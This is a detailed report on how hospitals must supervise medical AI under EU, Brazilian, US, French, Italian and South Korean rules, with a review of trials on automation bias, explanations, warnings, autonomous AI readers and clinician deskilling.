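An *oversight committee* is a standing hospital body of clinical, legal and technical members with power over which AI tools the hospital uses and how. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions one, and much of their wording suggests oversight by individuals instead, since both articles assign it to natural persons. The Commission's original proposal was ambiguous about whether only human beings can exercise oversight, and according to Griesel and Matschak the later text made clear that only they can. A committee consists of human beings, but as a body it cannot watch the screen or press the stop button.

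Article 14(5) also supports this argument, because it requires more than one person only for biometric identification, which suggests that the legislators chose not to require this elsewhere. A regulator that demanded a committee from every hospital would also have difficulty reconciling this with Article 26(3), which leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The argument in favour starts from the five abilities in Article 14(4). The night-shift radiologist can interpret a flag and override it, but she may lack the data to monitor the tool's performance and the authority to stop it for the whole hospital. A data analyst may have the data but lack the clinical competence to interpret an image. If no one person can do all five things, the hospital has to divide them among several people, and somebody has to coordinate their work. The plural "natural persons" permits this, but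 it is weak evidence because legal texts often use the plural to mean one or more.

Current thinking about oversight supports this division of tasks. The framework by Gaube and colleagues gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologists on duty review its flags, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for *drift*, a change in the tool's performance over time. AESIA's guide recommends a multidisciplinary structure that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. However, neither the framework nor the guide is law, and an organisation could divide the tasks this way without convening a committee.

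The text requires people who can together do what Article 14(4) describes, but lets the hospital decide how to organise them. A committee is one lawful way to coordinate them, and it could hold the power to suspend a tool, which the hospital needs to comply with Article 26(5). The committee could not replace the overseers, because the hospital would still breach Article 26(2) if it had assigned nobody to oversee the X-ray tool.

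## Checking what other legal systems require

Unlike the EU's AI Act, Brazil's medical rules have required some hospitals to set up an AI committee since August 2026, although doctors and lawyers disagree about which hospitals the rules cover. The United States, France, Italy and South Korea also have rules on human control of medical AI, but none of the main ones requires a hospital to create a dedicated body. Four points matter to a hospital in any of these countries: who must oversee a tool, what that person must do, whether the hospital needs a dedicated body, and who enforces the rule.

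### Brazil: the physician's duties

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM), which sets the professional rules for the country's doctors, made human supervision of medical AI compulsory in Resolution 2,454/2026 (CFM, 2026). Article 15 states that the solutions AI systems propose "are not sovereign".

The duty falls on the treating physician, not on a separately appointed overseer. Under Article 4, doctors may use AI only as support and keep final responsibility for every clinical decision. They must weigh each recommendation against the patient's condition and the scientific evidence, stay informed about the system's known limits and biases, and record its use in the patient's file. They must also report failures and significant risks to the competent bodies.

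Under Article 18, only a doctor may make decisions on diagnosis, prognosis and prescription. This would probably rule out the prostate MRI software that clears low-risk scans without a radiologist, although the EU's AI Act does not appear to prohibit it. *Normatização do Uso da Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026), a position statement from the Brazilian college of radiology (CBR), states that no report or examination may be approved automatically without human supervision.

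The resolution also protects doctors who disagree with a tool. Under Article 19, they may decline to use it or switch it off in a given situation, taking responsibility for that choice. Nobody may penalise them for rejecting its advice if their own conduct is technically and ethically sound. Institutions should not impose targets or policies that subordinate doctors' conduct. The AI Act has no equally direct rule on targets. A Brazilian hospital that ranked its radiologists by how often they agreed with the X-ray tool would probably breach Article 19, but it is less clear whether a target for reading speed would.

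Patients may refuse the use of AI in their care. Staff can easily arrange this for the X-ray tool by leaving the patient's image in order of arrival, but a sepsis tool that scans every record on a ward would need a way to exclude one patient. The text is less clear about when patients must be told about the AI, because Article 5 gives them a right to know when it provides "relevant" support, while Article 11 covers any use.

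### Brazil: risk classes and Annex III

Before using a system, a Brazilian institution must classify its risk as low, medium, high or unacceptable. Low-risk software, such as appointment scheduling, does not directly influence diagnosis or treatment. Medium-risk software supports important decisions, and the resolution presumes that the doctor will catch its errors before they cause harm. High-risk software directly influences critical medical decisions or takes automated actions with serious clinical consequences. It needs the most rigorous validation, regular audits and continuous monitoring. The resolution does not define the unacceptable class.

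CBR puts the great majority of diagnostic imaging tools in the medium class because a radiologist can correct their mistakes. That is reasonable for software that marks a suspicious spot on an image the radiologist is already reading. It is less reasonable for the X-ray queue, where the harm is delay, which the radiologist cannot undo. A Brazilian hospital with the same tool would be wise to treat it as high-risk.

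The medium class therefore depends on an assumption about clinicians' behaviour that the EU's classification does not make.

Article 14 requires any institution or doctor that develops or contracts an AI system to set up internal governance, including the measures in Annex III. Some of these are firm duties and others are closer to purchasing preferences. The institution must:

- disclose what its AI systems are for, what types of data they use and how people supervise them, for instance in regular plain-language reports;
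- monitor outputs continuously, compare results between population groups, and adjust, retrain or restrict a biased system at once;
- manage each system through testing, deployment, periodic review and controlled updates;
- give medical councils, prosecutors and other legitimate bodies suitable access to audit and monitoring reports.

It should also prefer systems that connect easily with others and can be adapted to local conditions, including through further training on local data. Annex III makes the institution's technical director responsible for supervision and for the rules on safety, ethics and transparency. The director, a doctor, answers to the medical council for the institution's services.

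The drafting is uneven. Annex III requires continuous monitoring of outputs for bias, while Annex II allows regular but not necessarily continuous monitoring of medium-risk systems. If a serious bias cannot be removed, the institution must withdraw the system "as provided in" Article 10(2), but Article 10 has no paragraph 2.

In *Governança Setorial da Inteligência Artificial na Medicina*, a legal analysis of the resolution, Domingues and Urtubeny identify a more serious gap: CFM gives few concrete criteria for technical validation, so each hospital has to devise its own method almost from scratch. They also warn that the doctor's final say may become a formality if doctors lack the training to judge a tool's output.

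### Which Brazilian hospitals need a commission

Article 14 requires health institutions that adopt *sistemas próprios* ("own systems") to set up an AI and Telemedicine Commission under medical coordination and subordinate to the technical directorate. The commission must ensure compliance with Annex III and the ethical use of the system. Annex I, which defines twenty terms, does not define "own systems".

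On the narrow reading, the phrase means systems that an institution built itself or had built for it. The law firm Machado Meyer's translation, "proprietary AI systems", fits this reading, although in English a vendor's product can be proprietary too. The structure of Article 14 also supports it, because the opening sentence covers anyone who "develops or contracts" a system, and CFM could have repeated those words if it had wanted every buyer to have a commission.

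CBR reads the duty broadly, as applying to institutions that use AI in clinical practice. Mayer Brown's *Brazilian CFM Issues Resolution on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2026) likewise lists the commission among the general obligations of medical institutions. The broad reading fits the commission's purpose, which is to enforce Annex III, because that annex binds buyers as well as builders. "Adopt" is also an odd verb for software that a hospital wrote itself. The word "own" may distinguish the institution's systems from the apps that individual doctors bring to work, since Article 14 addresses both institutions and doctors.

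The checklist in the Brazilian Medical Association's guide *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026) calls for institutions to appoint a medical coordinator "when indicated" or an AI commission.

The narrow reading has better support in the text, but its boundary is uncertain. A hospital that buys a model and retrains it on its own images, as Annex III encourages, may well count as having its own system. Under Article 22, CFM decides questions of interpretation that the regional medical councils raise. If its answer creates a new duty, CFM must allow a transition period when compliance without one would be disproportionate. This makes waiting for an answer less risky for a hospital that has only bought tools.

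A large hospital might still prefer to set up the commission now, since it must do the Annex III work anyway. Setting one up is a bigger burden for small clinics. Domingues and Urtubeny expect large hospitals to create commissions, validation procedures and audits more easily, while smaller institutions may comply only partly or only on paper.

A hospital that must have the commission may still lack a full oversight committee. CFM requires a doctor to coordinate the commission but does not require it to include a lawyer, engineer or data specialist. CFM also places the commission below the technical director and does not expressly give it the power to suspend a tool.

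### Brazil: enforcement and the dispute over authority

Under Article 23, the resolution takes effect 180 days after publication. CFM published it on 27 February 2026, so it took effect on 26 August. *Paciente pode recusar IA no atendimento médico?* (Batista, 2026) gives the same date. Mayer Brown gives 10 August, 180 days after CFM adopted the text. The resolution applies to systems already in use, so Brazilian hospitals have no equivalent of the EU's exemption for older systems.

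The regional councils of medicine enforce the rules. Doctors who breach them face ethical sanctions, but the resolution sets no penalty for institutions.

Machado Meyer describes CFM's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI systems as "questionable". This is a serious objection. Domingues and Urtubeny classify the resolution as a norm of professional ethics that ranks below statute. A medical council can discipline a doctor who lets software decide on a treatment, but it is less clear that it can tell a hospital's owners how to organise their governance or a software company how to design its product.

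The councils could avoid part of this problem by bringing proceedings against the technical director, a doctor with responsibilities under Annex III, without claiming power over the hospital as a company. If a court accepted the objection, the physician's own duties would probably remain in force, and the commission would be among the provisions most at risk.

A general AI law could give hospital governance in Brazil a firmer basis. The Senate has passed such a law, Bill 2,338/2023, but on 1 October 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

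### United States: federal law

American device law regulates the makers of medical software and does not require hospitals to appoint overseers. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, based partly on whether a clinician can review its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exclusion (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), so the chest X-ray tool remains a device.

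To be excluded entirely from device regulation, software must also be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the statute's aim that the professional should not "rely primarily" on those recommendations.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and again on 29 January. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's position is that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The agency has not explained when a decision is time-critical. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within the hour seems a likely example, so its maker should expect device regulation.

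The guidance is more lenient in other respects. The FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation if it meets the other criteria. Previously, the software had to offer a list of recommendations.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a hospital can use it when buying software. According to the National Law Review, the agency recommends that makers state the intended users and patients, identify the data the software needs, and describe its development and validation in plain language. A hospital whose supplier cannot provide this information will have trouble arguing that its doctors review the software's advice independently.

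Rules for generative AI are still at an early stage. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers are lobbying the agency to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Brazil's medical council has instead placed the main burden on the physician. According to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI and finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

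A US federal anti-discrimination rule binds hospitals directly. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital. The 2024 regulation under it, at 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to *patient care decision support tools*. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

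The rule covers non-automated tools as well as AI, so it would apply to a paper warning chart that adds points for age. A chest X-ray model that takes only pixels as input might not trigger the duty to look for variables such as age or sex, even if it works less well for women. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

The regulation does not require a committee or a clinician's review of each result. But when the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider whether the hospital has a process for evaluating the tools it adopts. A committee's records could help show that the hospital has such a process.

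### United States: state laws and accreditation

State laws more often require a clinician's decision or review, though only for particular uses. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they stay within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The review duty clearly covers a drafted note that includes a diagnosis, but it is less certain whether a flag on an X-ray queue is a "record". The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

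Illinois has a stricter law for psychotherapy. Since August 2025, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions there, and a licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. The state's professional licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

California's Senate Bill 1120 requires a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make any decision to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It binds health plans and insurers, not hospitals. Assembly Bill 3030 does apply to hospitals. When they use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients, they must add a notice saying so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

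Joint guidance issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group, comes closest to recommending an oversight committee. It advises hospitals to set up a formal governance structure with clinical, technical and compliance expertise. It also recommends that they test a tool on their own patients and equipment before use (*local validation*), then monitor it and report safety events confidentially.

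All of this guidance is voluntary. It is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. The guidance may still influence what courts and insurers come to regard as good practice.

### France: the human guarantee

French hospitals must follow both the AI Act and an older national rule, Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, which the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 introduced. French writers usually call the principle behind it the *garantie humaine*, or human guarantee, although the article does not use the phrase.

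The article applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device whose algorithm learned from large amounts of data. The professional must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, is told the resulting interpretation. Professionals must also know that the device is in use and have access to the patient data it processed and the results. The device's designers must make sure that users can understand how it works.

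These provisions give clinicians much of the information they need for oversight. But despite the statute's use of the word "guarantee", they do not expressly require anyone to check each result, monitor performance or stop a failing tool, and the article contains no penalty of its own.

The more ambitious part of the idea is the *collège de garantie humaine*, a panel promoted by Ethik-IA, a French initiative on AI ethics in health care. It includes doctors, other health professionals, patient representatives and the tool's designers. The members periodically re-examine a selection of cases, compare the software's results with a fresh human opinion, and recommend changes. This is mainly system supervision. Article L. 4001-3 does not require hospitals to set up a panel.

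How useful such a panel is depends heavily on how it selects cases, because random samples catch few rare errors, as with the prostate scans. At the example hospital, a panel that reread 100 randomly chosen unflagged images would have only about a 17% chance of finding an urgent case. It would learn far more by taking the 800 urgent findings that radiologists reported and checking which ones the tool had not flagged.

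### Italy and South Korea

Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, has been in force since October 2025. Article 7 treats AI in health care as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and always leaves the decision to doctors. Patients have a right to know when AI is in use, and the systems must be checked and updated periodically to minimise errors. The article does not require a committee or say how closely a doctor must examine a result before deciding.

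South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and classes AI used in medical devices as "high-impact". Article 34 requires businesses that supply such AI, or services based on it, to provide for human management and supervision. Under the statute's definitions, a hospital that only uses a tool it has bought is probably a user, not one of these businesses. The duty would then be closer to the European design requirement than to the European requirement for deployers. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act but has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

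### The rules compared

| System and status | Who must oversee | Main duty | Hospital body required? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: law, from August 2028 for most AI devices | People the hospital assigns | Monitor, override and stop the system | No | Market surveillance authorities |
| Brazil, Resolution 2,454/2026: binding professional rule, authority disputed | The treating physician; the technical director for the institution | Judge each recommendation, record AI use, apply Annex III | Yes, for "own systems" | Regional councils of medicine |
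| US device law: statute, with non-binding FDA guidance | Nobody at the hospital | Makers of exempt software must enable independent review | No | FDA |
| US anti-discrimination rule: law | The hospital | Find tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk | No | Office for Civil Rights |
| Texas and Illinois: state law | The licensed professional | Review AI-created records (Texas) or therapy plans (Illinois) | No | Attorney general (Texas); licensing department (Illinois) |
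| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI: voluntary | The hospital's governance structure | Validate locally, monitor, report safety events | Recommended | Nobody |
| France, Article L. 4001-3: law; panels voluntary | The health professional | Inform the patient; have access to data and results | No | No penalty in the article |
| Italy, Law 132/2025: law | The medical profession | Make the final decision | No | No penalty in Article 7 |
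| South Korea, AI Basic Act: law | Businesses supplying high-impact AI | Provide for human supervision | No | Ministry of Science and ICT |

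## Testing whether a clinician's review catches AI errors

Many rules on medical AI rely on a clinician to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers test this by giving clinicians cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Ideally they measure accuracy with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, because without the no-advice results they can't tell whether the AI misled clinicians or they would have made the same mistake alone. In most of these experiments, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, sometimes much less. Clinicians with AI can still do better overall than clinicians without it if the advice is right often enough.

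### Doctors using language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases, while the other half received unaltered advice.

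About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored their diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If accuracy on those did not change, it fell by about 28 points on the three cases with faulty advice.

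The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the faulty advice was worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* allows a rough comparison. In that trial, also in Pakistan, 58 trained physicians averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources. The two trials may have used different cases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an assistant with errors in half its answers could still have been better than none.

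An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit. It tested 50 physicians on complex written cases, and the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Sánchez (2026), in the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that training may explain part of the difference between the trials. Baseline scores probably matter too, since physicians who score 74% unaided have much less room to improve than those who score 43%.

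### Treating acute respiratory failure

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues used errors that a real model had made. They recruited 259 clinicians, mostly in hospital medicine, in nine US states and showed them records of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or some combination. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the model's three predictions was wrong or otherwise unsuitable to show.

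On the conditions the model got wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. The clinicians who saw the predictions treated more patients who did not need treatment (the false positive rate rose from 40% to 55%) and left more patients who needed treatment untreated (the false negative rate rose from 31% to 41%).

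A second group of clinicians used a version that hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. If the clinicians had ignored the message, their accuracy should have returned to 62%. It reached 55%, a shortfall that could be due to chance. Unnecessary treatment fell back to its original level, but the false negative rate stayed at 42%. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

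This matters for any tool that flags only some cases, because clinicians may treat its silence as information. The version in the experiment was also better than anything a hospital could buy, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real product has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

The wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Accuracy fell slightly less among clinicians who had used decision-support software before. The study was too small to test these differences properly. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the later errors.

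### Earlier experiments with images

The older experiments on mammograms found larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the readers reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they made errors on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

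Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to a hospital because the AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and no product in clinical use is wrong in 30% of cases. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, since frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious.

An eye-tracking study is more relevant to the chest X-ray tool because it looked at cancers the software had failed to flag. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than normal practice would.

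Readers showed the same weakness with the simpler computer-aided detection software that preceded current AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong prompts from this software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. It also describes a 2021 experiment led by Susanne Gaube, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whatever the label, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

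| Who took part | Source of the errors | No AI | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 AI-trained physicians | Researchers altered the advice on 3 of 6 cases | – | 84.9% | 73.3% (half the cases) |
| 259 hospital clinicians | The model's own wrong predictions | 62% | – | 50% |
| 27 radiologists reading mammograms | Researchers invented wrong ratings for 12 of 40 | – | 79.7% to 82.3% | 19.8% to 45.5% |
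| 10 breast-screening readers | Cancers the AI had missed | 71% | – | 39% |

Dashes mark comparisons that the experiments did not make or that involve different cases. Each experiment measured accuracy differently, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

### Explanations, training and warnings

Makers of medical AI often add explanations so that clinicians can check the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats in an experiment with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases. GPT-4 gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of how it reached its answer. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place. A control group had no AI.

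Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists' answers matched the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step account and 30.6% of the time with hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so radiologists who saw that account had better advice. Their advantage was not significant on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

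Radiologists were worst at catching errors when the model gave a ranked list of diagnoses. They gave the model's top diagnosis in 80% of the cases where both that diagnosis and its justification were wrong. This was surprising because considering several diagnoses is a standard way to avoid premature conclusions. However, the model made different mistakes in each format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

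Explanations attached to images also have a poor record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour's group in which deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanation methods produce an approximation after the model has made its prediction, and two methods can give contradictory accounts of the same result. Such an explanation may persuade a doctor without helping them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

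There is less evidence on training. Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from bad advice, but all of them had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to show whether or how much it helped. A hospital should still train its staff, though it would be unwise to treat the training as proof that they can catch errors.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw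 the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

The plausible range for that gain is 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The method also fails if all three models make the same error, because the light would then be green and the doctor might be even less likely to object. Still, a signal that singles out a doubtful result is more useful to an overseer than a general reminder about automation bias, though Article 14 of the AI Act may require only the reminder.

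### When wrong advice does little harm

Some recent studies find much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists were more accurate with AI help than without it. Of their 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, only 12 (0.2%) replaced a correct unaided diagnosis with the model's wrong answer.

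In the same trial, pathologists often failed to catch the model's errors. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The software did little damage because most of its mistakes were on cases that pathologists also found hard, but this made the pathologists a weak check on it. A hospital that relies on clinicians to review AI output needs clinicians whose errors differ from the software's, and a low rate of AI-induced harm does not show that it has them.

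*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, measured automation bias at about 7% and concluded that it was not the main bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. The notes of physicians with and without the chatbot were practically indistinguishable. This suggests that physicians were not copying wholesale, but it does not show how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

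The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this variation to differences in task, interface and accountability. Neither the 7% nor the collapse in the mammography experiment should be treated as the normal effect.

Automation bias can occur even when AI improves results overall. Suppose that correct advice raises accuracy by *a* percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by *b* points, and the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The average change is (1 − *e*)*a* − *eb*, which is positive when *e* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). In Jabbour's study, wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points. If correct ones raised it by 5 points (an assumed figure), AI would help on average as long as it was wrong in fewer than 29% of cases. Patients whose cases it got wrong would still be worse off, and the purpose of oversight is to prevent that harm.

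### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining clinicians and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms.

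The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Sánchez reports that reading workload fell by 44% and notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

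The reading procedure may account for much of the success. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The hospital therefore used its second readings for the women most likely to have cancer. Radiologists also saw the AI's findings as they read.

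In the Norwegian data from the study of AI versions, the version used in Sweden gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same share held in Sweden, roughly one in 18 top-scoring examinations would contain a detectable cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest. Readers know to look carefully at top-scoring examinations, and a colleague also reads them.

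In the same data, only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score, so more than half would have gone to a single reader with a lower score attached. Reliance on the software could do harm in these cases, although the trial shows that the gains outweighed any such harm overall. Because the researchers compared two whole procedures, the trial can't show how often a radiologist found a cancer that the AI had missed.

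Extra readings for high scores cannot fully explain what AI adds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in Korea's screening programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the detection rate was 13.8% higher with AI support and recalls did not change significantly. The study was not randomised, but its single-reader setting is closer to the example hospital's X-ray department than the Swedish one is.

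### Removing the human reader

If people sometimes make the AI's results worse, a hospital might do better using the AI alone. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the cases, well above the physicians who could consult it. In the Pakistani trial of trained physicians, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. Newer models are considerably stronger than GPT-4, so the gap may have widened.

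Written cases favour the software, however, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. A model that excels on written cases may do less well when a confused patient gives a misleading history, and no trial described here has tested a model alone under those conditions.

The argument for removing the clinician who reads the images is stronger for narrow imaging tasks. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists at detecting breast cancer. It detected 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (plausible range 0.93 to 1.04), while one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many. For diabetic eye disease, an autonomous system tested on 900 people met the US Food and Drug Administration's targets without a specialist checking its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

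ScreenTrustCAD also gave people a different role. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists read without seeing the AI results, and that examinations the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. A radiologist who has not seen the software's answer cannot defer to it. This independence makes the human check valuable, though it takes more time than a quick review.

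Without routine review, hospitals lose one way to notice that software has stopped working. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 British examinations, against 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough that they had to adjust the threshold. If the AI had been working autonomously, someone would have needed to spot this before patients were harmed.

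Clinicians do not reliably spot such failures either. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. According to Sánchez, nobody had noticed this in routine use.

For a narrow task, a hospital could reasonably drop the routine reader if the software matches human readers on local patients and someone tracks its results over time. Accuracy alone would not justify this where the law or the provider's instructions require a reader, as Brazil's medical rules probably would. The case for leaving open-ended diagnosis to software is much weaker, because a hospital would struggle even to define which answers count as errors.

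### Loss of skill

Clinicians who work with AI every day may become worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced polyp-detecting software with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The rate was still lower after they adjusted for other factors.

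This comparison over time did not use random assignment. Sánchez points out that changes in the patients, the season or other trends could explain the fall, and calls it an early signal. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges similar caution.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, their final figure did not differ from their starting figure.

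The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws a tool permanently, but would be less reassuring for one whose tool fails for an afternoon, because its staff, like the Polish endoscopists, would be working unaided during a period when they otherwise use AI.

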